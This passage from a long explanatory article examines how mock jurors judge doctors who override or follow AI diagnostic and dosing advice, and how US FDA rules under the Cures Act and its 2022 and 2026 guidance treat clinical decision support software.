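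Vallbona thought the legal position was probably the same as before, since courts already judged doctors by the standards of practice in their community and hospital. But the program compared each dose with fixed limits drawn from other doctors' data, and it was hard to see how such limits could allow for how quickly an individual patient's body used and excreted a drug. Vallbona therefore wanted the warnings to carry no more weight than those in a textbook. Lawyers had long regarded textbooks as hearsay, an out-of-court statement that usually cannot be used to prove what it asserts.

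But a record that a doctor overrode a warning is more dangerous to the doctor than a textbook. The hearsay rule doesn't stop a patient's lawyer from using the record to show that the doctor saw the warning. Radiologists now face the same problem, according to *Radiologist burnout*, because some institutions permanently record AI findings on the stored scans.

Since no American court seems to have ruled on a doctor who overrode an AI system, the best evidence on how jurors would react comes from experiments. Researchers describe an invented lawsuit to members of the public and ask them to judge the doctor. These experiments cover only overrides that ended badly, because nobody sues when the patient recovers.

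### A missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They wrote two cases in which a radiologist was on trial for missing something on a CT scan. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

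The brain case had 652 participants and the lung case had 682, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Each person read one of five versions, chosen at random:

- The radiologist worked without AI.
- The AI also found nothing.
- The AI also found nothing, and participants learned that 1 per cent of its "normal" results were wrong. This is its false omission rate.
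- The AI found the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed.
- The AI found the abnormality, and participants learned that 50 per cent of its flags were false alarms. This is its false discovery rate.

The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient in four of the versions.

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
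| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI also missed it, with its 1% error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |

In the brain case, a correct flag from the AI raised support for the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with no AI. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 130 people, and chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups by about six points. So the effect is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. In the lung case, the increase was about 14 points. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about the AI changed.

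The AI's agreement did not help the radiologist nearly as much. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports no significant difference between an AI that also missed the abnormality and no AI. Participants became much more lenient in the brain case only when they also learned how rarely the AI's "normal" results were wrong.

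Giving participants the AI's false discovery rate also helped the radiologist. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that fewer participants ruled against the doctor when they had data on the AI's errors. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says this is because people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and have more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

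This explanation fits the effect of the 50 per cent rate but not that of the 1 per cent rate. Participants who learned that only 1 per cent of the AI's "normal" results were wrong had more reason to trust it. More likely, they thought the bleed was very hard to see, since even an apparently excellent program had missed it. Error rates therefore helped the radiologist by making a computer that disagreed look unreliable and one that agreed look reliable.

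### What a flag proves

A hypothetical example shows why jurors need an error rate. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 brain scans through a tool, and 10 of the patients have a bleed. The tool flags nine of those 10 patients' scans, but it also flags 50 scans with no bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 940 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

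Only nine of the 59 flags are correct, or about 15 per cent. A radiologist who knew only that the tool had flagged a scan would be right 85 per cent of the time to say there was no bleed. The tool catches nine bleeds out of ten, but healthy scans are so common that its mistakes on about 5 per cent of them (50 out of 990) outnumber all the real bleeds.

A lawsuit will come from one of the nine correct flags, because the other 50 flagged patients had no bleed for the radiologist to miss. The jurors therefore know that the computer was right, which the radiologist could not have known when looking at the scan. At that point, the flag had only a 15 per cent chance of being correct. But if the jurors also hear that the tool catches 90 per cent of bleeds, they may conclude that the radiologist ignored a nearly certain warning.

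The flag still has some value as evidence. It raised the probability of a bleed from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, which is a very good reason to look again before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse. A radiologist who ignored the flag and never looked again might well be negligent. If the radiologist did look again, the main question is whether a competent colleague would have seen the bleed. The flag is little help in answering that unless jurors also know whether the tool tends to find only obvious bleeds or can detect ones people usually miss.

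An error rate can also mislead. In this example, the tool's false omission rate is one in 941, or about 0.1 per cent. A worthless program that never flagged anything would give 1,000 "normal" results, 10 of them wrong. Its false omission rate would be 1 per cent, the same figure that made Bernstein's participants much more lenient. A juror can't tell whether 1 per cent is good without knowing how common bleeds are among the patients scanned.

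Each lawyer could give the jury an accurate but one-sided figure. The patient's lawyer would say that the tool catches 90 per cent of bleeds, and the radiologist's lawyer that 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. The full table would be fairer to both sides, and an expert witness could explain it in a few minutes. However, a hospital's figures may differ from the developer's, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common bleeds are among its patients.

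### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty by working differently, and published the results in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the clot-dissolving drug t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage.

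The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of the 142 people who read this version, 106 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. In the second, the radiologist interpreted the scan without AI and then again with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 140 people who read this version, 74 (52.9 per cent) sided with the patient.

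The difference is 22 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that participants were almost 50 per cent more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these figures is 41 per cent. The result for a single reading is very close to the 72.9 per cent in the first experiment, which makes both more believable. The result for two readings is close to what the first experiment found without AI, so the second reading may have removed most of the penalty.

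Jurors have some legal basis for favoring a doctor who interprets a scan twice, because that doctor has taken more care than one who interprets it once. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* also suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that can hardly be the reason here, because the radiologist had rejected the machine's finding.

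The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered. In the second version, the radiologist looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Participants may have valued the extra look or the independence of the first opinion. A version in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's result on the screen would help separate these. The AI found the bleed in both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether a second reading helps a doctor when the AI misses the bleed too.

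### When following the computer protects the doctor

In an earlier study, *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about doctors whose patients had bad outcomes. The doctor had agreed with a computer aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or not used one. Participants found less fault with doctors who had agreed with the aid or followed it. They blamed a doctor who defied the aid about as much as one who had not used one.

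In the 2006 experiment, doctors who defied a computer lost the protection that agreeing with it gave them but faced no extra penalty, whereas Bernstein's participants did penalize defiance. People may expect more of computers now than they did 20 years ago, but the two experiments also differed in their cases and questions, so they are weak evidence that attitudes have changed.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested legal scholars' prediction that doctors would increase their risk of liability by following a computer that recommended unusual treatment. The scholars argued that malpractice law favours standard care. If they were right, the law could discourage doctors from using AI that tailors treatment to the patient.

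The experiment, run in March 2020, used scenarios about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 milligrams every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability.

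In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive, rather than leaving the decision to a jury. The table arranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

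| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows are the most useful for a doctor who is thinking of overriding a computer. In both, the patient received the standard dose and was harmed, but in the second the AI had recommended a different dose. In 2020 that disagreement lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points. The AI's support raised the rating of a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose by the same amount, from 3.87 to 5.09. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had agreed with the doctor. American participants therefore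 cared about both standard care and the computer's advice, but they gave more weight to the computer's advice.

When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care was no safer from liability. This contradicts the scholars' prediction, at least for this case. Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law might even encourage doctors to use AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the American pattern was the same a few years later. But it was much weaker, with the AI's support worth 0.42 points instead of 1.22 and standard care 0.29 instead of 0.68. The participants came from a different commercial panel, so Americans had not necessarily become less impressed by AI. Even so, a doctor should not rely on the large effect of 2020.

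The German doctors gave higher ratings overall than either group of laypeople. They rated a colleague who gave the standard dose only slightly lower when the AI had advised against it (5.79) than when the AI had recommended it (6.03), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated a colleague who gave the nonstandard dose clearly lower when the AI had recommended the standard dose (5.31) than when it had recommended the nonstandard one (6.07). Sticking to standard care may therefore protect a doctor more when medical experts judge the case than when laypeople do, although the sample of 248 doctors was too small to settle this.

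In all these comparisons, the patient was harmed whatever the doctor decided. The AI therefore appeared to have been right when the doctor rejected its advice and wrong when the doctor accepted it. Participants may have cared less about whether the doctor followed the computer than about whether a better choice had been available. Experiments could separate the two by including a doctor who rejects advice that also turns out to be wrong, for example because both doses would have harmed the patient.

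### Patients' opinion of doctors who use a computer

In a separate experiment with 59 undergraduates, Pezzo and Pezzo found that a decision aid made a doctor look less bad after a bad outcome, but also less good after a good one. The participants seemed to give the computer part of both the blame and the credit.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, found a similar loss of credit in four experiments. Students imagined they had a possible broken ankle or a blood clot in the leg, 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room considered the ankle case, and 131 medical students read about a doctor and a patient. All the groups gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to a doctor who used no computer aid. Using an aid from a prestigious medical centre did not improve a doctor's rating.

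Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested whether patients thought less of doctors for using a computer or for seeking help at all. Participants rated a doctor who used a computer lower than one who had no help, but they did not mark down a doctor who consulted an expert colleague.

O'Reilly (2013), in *Patient respect drops when doctors diagnose with computer*, reported that the study involved 543 college students, and that patients in earlier research had graded doctors who used a computer about 10 per cent lower. Shaffer suggested that the computer might intrude on the relationship between patient and doctor, and expected older people to react more strongly. In one of the 2013 experiments, people who felt more in control of their own health were more negative about computer-aided care.

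On average, the Stanford physicians of 1980 had not expected patients to think less of a doctor who used a consultation system, so they seem to have been slightly too optimistic. But these experiments took place before most people had used AI, so they are not a reliable guide to what patients think in 2026. They also measured respect for a doctor before anything had gone wrong, not blame after an injury. A patient could think a doctor less skilled for consulting a computer and still be angrier if the doctor ignored its advice.

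### Does too much blame fall on the doctor?

In March 2025, Christopher Myers, Yemeng Lu-Myers and Shefali Patil argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator", as Bettelheim quotes them. Until there are laws about medical AI, they expect liability to depend largely on whom people consider at fault. In their view, people blame the doctor when something goes wrong because they see the doctor as controlling the technology. The article cites research in which people consistently held doctors more liable than AI vendors, health care organisations or regulators.

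The word "unduly" depends on the claim that doctors have less control than people think. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) explains that doctors can make two opposite mistakes, relying on AI when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. They often can't see how the system reached its recommendation, so they don't know which mistake they risk making. Myers called the resulting burden "almost superhuman". In McCombs School of Business' *Who’s to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), he compared it to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying it.

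As with the heart-screening program, it matters whether the doctor could have caught the mistake without knowing how the software worked. A radiologist can examine the brain scan directly, but a cancer doctor may have no independent way to check whether an unusual dose suits the patient. Holding the cancer doctor fully responsible seems much less fair, especially if the hospital chose the program and made it part of routine care.

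In the dosing experiments, American participants were more lenient towards doctors who followed bad advice than towards those who rejected good advice. If jurors reacted the same way, doctors could escape the superhuman burden easily, if unsatisfactorily, by doing what the computer recommends. The risk of error would then fall mostly on patients.

Most of these experiments cannot show whether blame moves from the developer to the doctor, because participants judged only the doctor. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested this more directly, though not in medicine. It asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harm involving generative AI, in cases about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. They could blame the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the AI, or the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. They then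 learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again. Much of the AI's share went to the user and the victim.

In a hospital, the doctor would usually be the user and the patient the victim. If people reacted the same way there, patients whom the Stanford physicians expected to blame the computer could end up blaming their doctors in court, and jurors might even blame the patient. But a patient who has a brain scan has much less influence over the AI than someone who asks a chatbot for a weight-loss plan, so jurors would probably have less reason to blame the patient.

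Myers and his co-authors recommend that health care organisations take on more of the work. They could give doctors checklists for evaluating AI advice, track when the advice is right, and let doctors practise with the systems in simulations. Tracking would be especially useful, because a hospital that counted its false alarms could give doctors and jurors the error rate they need.

### How much a mock juror resembles a jury

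Bernstein's participants were ordinary people, like real jurors, but they read short written cases. Real jurors would hear doctors for both sides testify and face cross-examination. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is important. An expert could point to the bleed on the scan, or explain why a careful radiologist might have mistaken it for something harmless, and that testimony could easily matter more than the AI's result.

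Researchers can make a mock trial more realistic by filming it. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, describe sending a filmed malpractice trial to 1,000 adults who were eligible for jury service. The film had eight versions, which differed in, among other things, whether the doctor had used the Alvarado score, a scoring aid for possible appendicitis. This method would suit the missed brain bleed well, because experts on each side could argue about the AI's false alarms.

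The percentages probably overstate how often patients would win in court. Even without AI, 56 per cent of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case, whereas defendants won about 78 per cent of recent verdicts in the review of American robotic-surgery cases. Real trials are not a random sample of lawsuits, since many more settle. Still, the differences between versions of an experiment are much better evidence than the percentages themselves, which don't show that a patient has a 73 per cent chance of winning.

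Discussion among jurors could make the computer's influence larger or smaller. If a court drew 12 people at random from a population in which 56.3 per cent favour the patient, as in the brain case without AI, at least seven would favour the patient before discussion in about 56 per cent of juries. If 72.9 per cent favour the patient, as they did when the AI had found the bleed, that would be true of about 92 per cent of juries. If the side that starts with a majority usually wins, the AI's finding would change jury verdicts more than it changes individual jurors' views. But a single juror who understands false alarms could change the others' minds.

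The researchers also removed people whom a court would have kept as jurors. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 participants for failing comprehension questions about the case, although including them did not change the main results. Tacconelli and colleagues analysed answers from 1,202 of their 2,291 American participants, after dropping those who did not finish or failed attention checks. Real jurors may also stop paying attention, but they usually sit through days of evidence and know that their decision has consequences.

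Participants in the dosing study did not have to decide whether the doctor's decision had caused the harm, because they were told that it had. In a real case about a brain bleed, the radiologist's lawyers might argue that the patient would have suffered brain damage anyway, and a correct flag from an AI system would not disprove this.

These weaknesses matter less for settlements than for verdicts. Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely result of a trial affects what the parties will accept to settle. A lawyer who believes that jurors dislike doctors who override computers may demand more money, and a malpractice insurer that shares that belief may pay it.

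### More tests for fear of a lawsuit

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatments mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim that radiologists who feared the consequences of disagreeing with AI might order more follow-up scans, which would raise costs and make patients anxious. The concern is reasonable, but the mock trials measured how laypeople judged doctors, not what doctors did. For the concern to come true, doctors would have to know about the penalty and order more scans because of it.

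Doctors probably would know how jurors would judge them. Pezzo and Pezzo's medical students correctly predicted how undergraduates would judge the doctors, although the students' own judgements were less harsh. Tacconelli and colleagues add that jurors' views can affect doctors' decisions indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers' advice, even if doctors don't think about jurors with each patient. For example, a hospital could require a follow-up test whenever a doctor disagrees with an AI flag.

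In the example of 1,000 scans, suppose that a careful radiologist would correctly dismiss all 50 false alarms but wrongly dismiss one of the nine real bleeds. A follow-up test for every flag would find that bleed but would also mean 50 unnecessary tests. That might be worthwhile if the test were a quick second look by a colleague. It would be much less worthwhile if the delay kept stroke patients from receiving a drug that works best when given early. With suspected lung cancer, a false alarm could lead to repeated scans, or to a biopsy that injures the lung.

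Even with the penalty for disagreement, AI could reduce the number of lawsuits that radiologists lose. Suppose that radiologists working alone miss 100 brain bleeds and all 100 patients sue. If the patients won as often as they did with Bernstein's participants, the radiologists would lose about 56 cases. If AI reduced the number of missed bleeds to 75, and had flagged all of them, the radiologists would lose about 55. A tool that prevented a quarter of the misses would therefore roughly offset the penalty, and one that prevented more would leave radiologists losing fewer cases than they would without AI.

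Double reading is less harmful to patients than extra tests because it requires no additional radiation or biopsies. Bettelheim doubts that radiologists will find the time for it, but they already interpret every scan once. If they did so before seeing the AI's result, most of the extra work would come from scans on which they and the AI disagreed. In the example, those would be at most 59 flagged scans, plus any unflagged scans on which the radiologist had seen a bleed.

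## How US device law treats software that a doctor can check

Malpractice law is mostly state law, but federal law governs whether a company may sell a decision program. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device can include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. Since the late 1980s, the FDA's treatment of decision software has depended largely on whether a doctor can check the advice before acting on it.

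A device maker generally has to follow federal quality rules and report serious injuries, and often needs the FDA's permission before selling the device. Companies usually get permission through the 510(k) process, by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA had approved more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices, over 96 per cent of them through this process.

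### The draft policy of the 1980s

In 1989, the FDA prepared a general statement on which computer products were devices and how it would regulate them. This became known as the "Draft Software Policy", according to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019). An earlier draft had appeared in 1987. The agency proposed not to actively regulate a program if a competent human could intervene before its output affected anyone's health, for example if a doctor used clinical judgement to check and interpret the advice. Unlike a program that adjusted a drug pump by itself, MYCIN would have fitted this description well, because a doctor read its advice and then decided what to prescribe.

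When the FDA reopened the question of regulating clinical software in 1996, the people who built and used it feared stricter rules. In 1997, the American Medical Informatics Association and several allied groups recommended that the agency exempt most clinical software and concentrate on high-risk systems that left little opportunity for a competent human to intervene. Under their proposal, hospitals would oversee their own systems, and developers would adopt a code of good business practice.

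The groups argued that the FDA had too little money to regulate every system effectively. Federal review before sale is also less suited to software than to pacemakers, because each hospital connects a program to its own laboratory and pharmacy systems and then keeps changing it. Developers had an obvious interest in this argument, but the American College of Physicians and the American Nurses Association, whose members would be the competent humans on whom the exemption relied, also supported it.

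The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005, by which time medical software had become too varied for one general policy. The idea that a competent human could check the software remained in use after the draft was withdrawn.

### What Congress exempted in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act became law on 13 December 2016. Section 3060 removed some decision software from the definition of a device, so that the FDA no longer had authority to regulate it as one. The software has to meet four conditions:

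1. **Input:** It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. **Content:** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. **Purpose:** It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
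4. **Independent review:** It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Software that advises patients or their families remains a device, since no professional checks the advice before it reaches them. Congress also let the health secretary bring exempt software back under device law, after a public comment period, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

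Suppose a doctor prescribes a common antibiotic to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. A program displays a warning that the combination can cause dangerous bleeding, with a link to the official drug label. The program has compared two drug names with published information, so it meets the conditions on input and content. It gives the treatment warning to a professional, who can open the label and read the same warning there. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists drug-interaction alerts of this kind among its examples of exempt software.

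The Cures Act does not exempt all software that a doctor can check. A model that detects bleeding on a brain scan is a device, however well it explains its output, because it analyses a medical image and so fails the condition on input. This is slightly odd, since a radiologist can check a flagged scan by looking at it, which may be easier than checking advice drawn from dozens of drug trials. The FDA had regulated image-reading software for many years, and Congress left that arrangement in place.

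Whether software is regulated as a device can depend on the form of its input, even when the medical question stays the same. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is regulated. A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings can be exempt, but not if it also measures the tumour on the image.

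MYCIN would be a difficult case. The doctor typed in laboratory findings, and the WHY and HOW commands helped show the basis for the advice. The FDA's examples of software it would not regulate include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. But MYCIN advised on patients with bacteria in their blood who could not wait for laboratory results, and the agency does not think a doctor has time for independent review when a decision is urgent.

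### The guidance of 2022 and its revision

The FDA first published a draft interpretation of the new law in December 2017. In *FDA Backs Off From Regulating Certain Types of Health Software*, Brennan (2017) quotes Commissioner Scott Gottlieb as saying that software would generally be excluded from regulation if a provider could independently review its basis.

The final version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), was stricter than many developers had hoped. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, the biggest change was that some predictive tools whose status had been unclear were now regulated as devices. The FDA also distinguished between supporting a doctor's judgement and directing it. A program that listed possible treatments supported the doctor, but one that gave a single specific answer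 directed the doctor and so remained a device.

McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute and was holding back useful software. They had a reasonable point about single answers, because adding two poor alternatives to a good recommendation does not make the good one easier for a doctor to check.

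On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The FDA still considers a single specific answer a directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It did not make clear how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

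Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) described the updates as incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger considered them more than minor and thought it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment. The four conditions are the same, but the difference is large for a company whose program gives only one answer. The FDA's choice not to enforce its rules is less secure than an exemption, because the agency could start enforcing them again without any change in the law.

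On 29 January, the FDA reissued the guidance with a small correction. It removed references to urgent decisions from its explanation of the condition about a program's purpose, but urgency still counts against a program under the condition about independent review. The table shows pairs of similar programs that the agency treats differently.

| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
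|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart trouble | Future risk, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk in the next 24 hours |
| Choosing care for back pain | Chronic low back pain | Acute pain after an injury |
| Predicting death around a lung transplant | Risk at 90 days and one year, for planning the operation | Risk during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements |
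| Planning treatment for cognitive impairment | Plan based on diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences | The same plan, with analysis of brain scans |

### What a doctor needs in order to check

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, the patients it is for, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the program should show relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the data. The agency applies this to proprietary software too, so a developer cannot keep the exemption by calling its method a trade secret.

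Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a brief summary of each study's strength, and the studies that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

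The example closest to modern AI is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Although doctors have plenty of time to consider its suggestions, the FDA calls it a device because they do not know which facts from the patient's record the program used, which of those facts most influenced the result, or whether the developer tested the program on separate data from a suitable mix of patients.

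A program loses its exemption if its developer does not disclose enough for doctors to check it. However, developers normally decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, so a company that overrates its own explanations may sell a program that the FDA has never examined.

### Does the doctor really check?

The legal test depends on what the developer intends and what the software makes possible. A drug interaction alert meets the test if the doctor could open the drug label, even if no doctor ever does. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to check whether users can understand the software's explanations, but it does not tell them to measure how often doctors review the advice once the software is in use.

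Lack of time makes it hard for doctors to check every recommendation. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and receives two recommendations for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes a day. The software could still qualify for the exemption if none of these decisions were urgent. In practice, the doctor would check the surprising recommendations and accept the rest.

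The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead a doctor to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because no recommendation appeared. It reasons that urgency makes the bias worse, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decision systems. It therefore treats a sepsis alarm as a device, because sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill within hours. But the bias persists when doctors have more time. In the Alabama heart-screening case, nobody interpreted the ultrasound film in the weeks between the tests and the patient's death.

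A doctor can often judge a program's advice without knowing how the program produced it, but not if the advice depends on a pattern in thousands of records that no doctor would notice. Independent review is therefore hardest when the program might add the most to what the doctor already knows.

Bettelheim describes a related problem that the AMA has raised. A program might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might be unable to verify what it used. The FDA's advice to flag missing data would help with incomplete laboratory results, but less with an outdated diagnosis, because nothing in the record would look missing.

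### Less control of software, more responsibility for doctors

The exemption reduces government control over software by relying on doctors to catch its mistakes, which makes it easier to blame a doctor who misses one. Malpractice law does not automatically follow federal device law, but a patient's lawyer could show the jury the developer's documentation and ask why the doctor had not read it. The developer could use the same documents to argue that the doctor was the learned intermediary who should have protected the patient.

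A patient can still sue the developer of exempt software under state law, though winning may be hard if a competent doctor should have noticed the mistake. The strongest federal protection from such lawsuits goes instead to some of the most heavily regulated products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In 1996, the Court had refused to give similar protection to a device cleared through 510(k), the route that most AI devices take.

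The best reply to these worries is that regulation also harms people. If a company had to seek clearance for every interaction alert, some hospitals would get the alerts later or not at all, and some patients would receive dangerous drug combinations in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, although it accepts that rules can err in either direction.

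This reply is convincing for the interaction alert, which a doctor can check in seconds, but weaker for an opaque model. The hospital association counts 1,240 approved AI devices, most of them from the previous three years, which suggests that device regulation has not stopped companies from developing complicated medical AI. The count does not show how many useful products companies abandoned or delayed because of the cost.

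The worst arrangement for doctors would be software that escapes FDA review because they can supposedly check its advice, used in a hospital that gives them no time to check it. The FDA could narrow the exemption, or hospitals could limit how much advice each doctor has to review. Either would be fairer than assuming that doctors have checked the advice because the software links to a study.

### The question of a new framework in 2026

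By November 2026, the FDA was considering whether it needed a new framework for AI-enabled devices. On 18 August it had published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about generative AI, which produces new text, images or other output in response to a request. On its page for the paper, the agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper covers only software that already counts as a device, so it would not by itself bring exempt decision software back under regulation.

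The FDA usually tests a program on a representative sample of inputs and checks whether the outputs are right. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's concern that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. A doctor can phrase the same question in many ways and may get a different answer each time.

Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* summarizes the paper's main ideas. The FDA would base its expectations on the clinical significance of what a device does and how independently it acts. A program that drafts a note for a doctor to edit would face lighter demands than one that orders a drug itself. Before sale, a device might have to pass a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. After sale,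 companies might have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose AI model it is built on.

The emphasis on independence builds on the older idea of a competent human checking the software. A doctor's involvement would be a matter of degree, whereas the Cures Act sets a single condition that software either meets or fails. A graded approach seems more realistic, but the FDA would still have to decide how much protection a hurried doctor provides.

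The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Gottlieb, who led the agency when it first interpreted the Cures Act, wanted Congress to go further. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he proposed separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thought such systems should be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated.

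### What hospitals and device makers want

Hospitals want developers to do most of the monitoring. In its December 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association argued that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their tools, because many are "black box" systems whose flaws are hard for hospitals to find. Small and rural hospitals may have no staff to look for them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups also argued to the FDA in October 2026 that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

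But in the same letter, the hospital association asked the FDA to confirm that its monitoring standards would not apply to exempt decision software, arguing that clinicians independently review the recommendations. The two requests are consistent only if exempt software is never a black box. The association also noted that developers often build decision tools for a particular problem and a short period, such as six months, so extra requirements could make them impractical.

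AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its existing approach. Bettelheim reports that it opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. In earlier comments that MedTech Dive quotes, AdvaMed argued that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring rules could harm patient safety and innovation, since companies already have to follow quality rules. Another industry group thought only AI that keeps learning after sale might need special monitoring. However, even a program that stays the same can become less accurate if a hospital's patients or equipment change.

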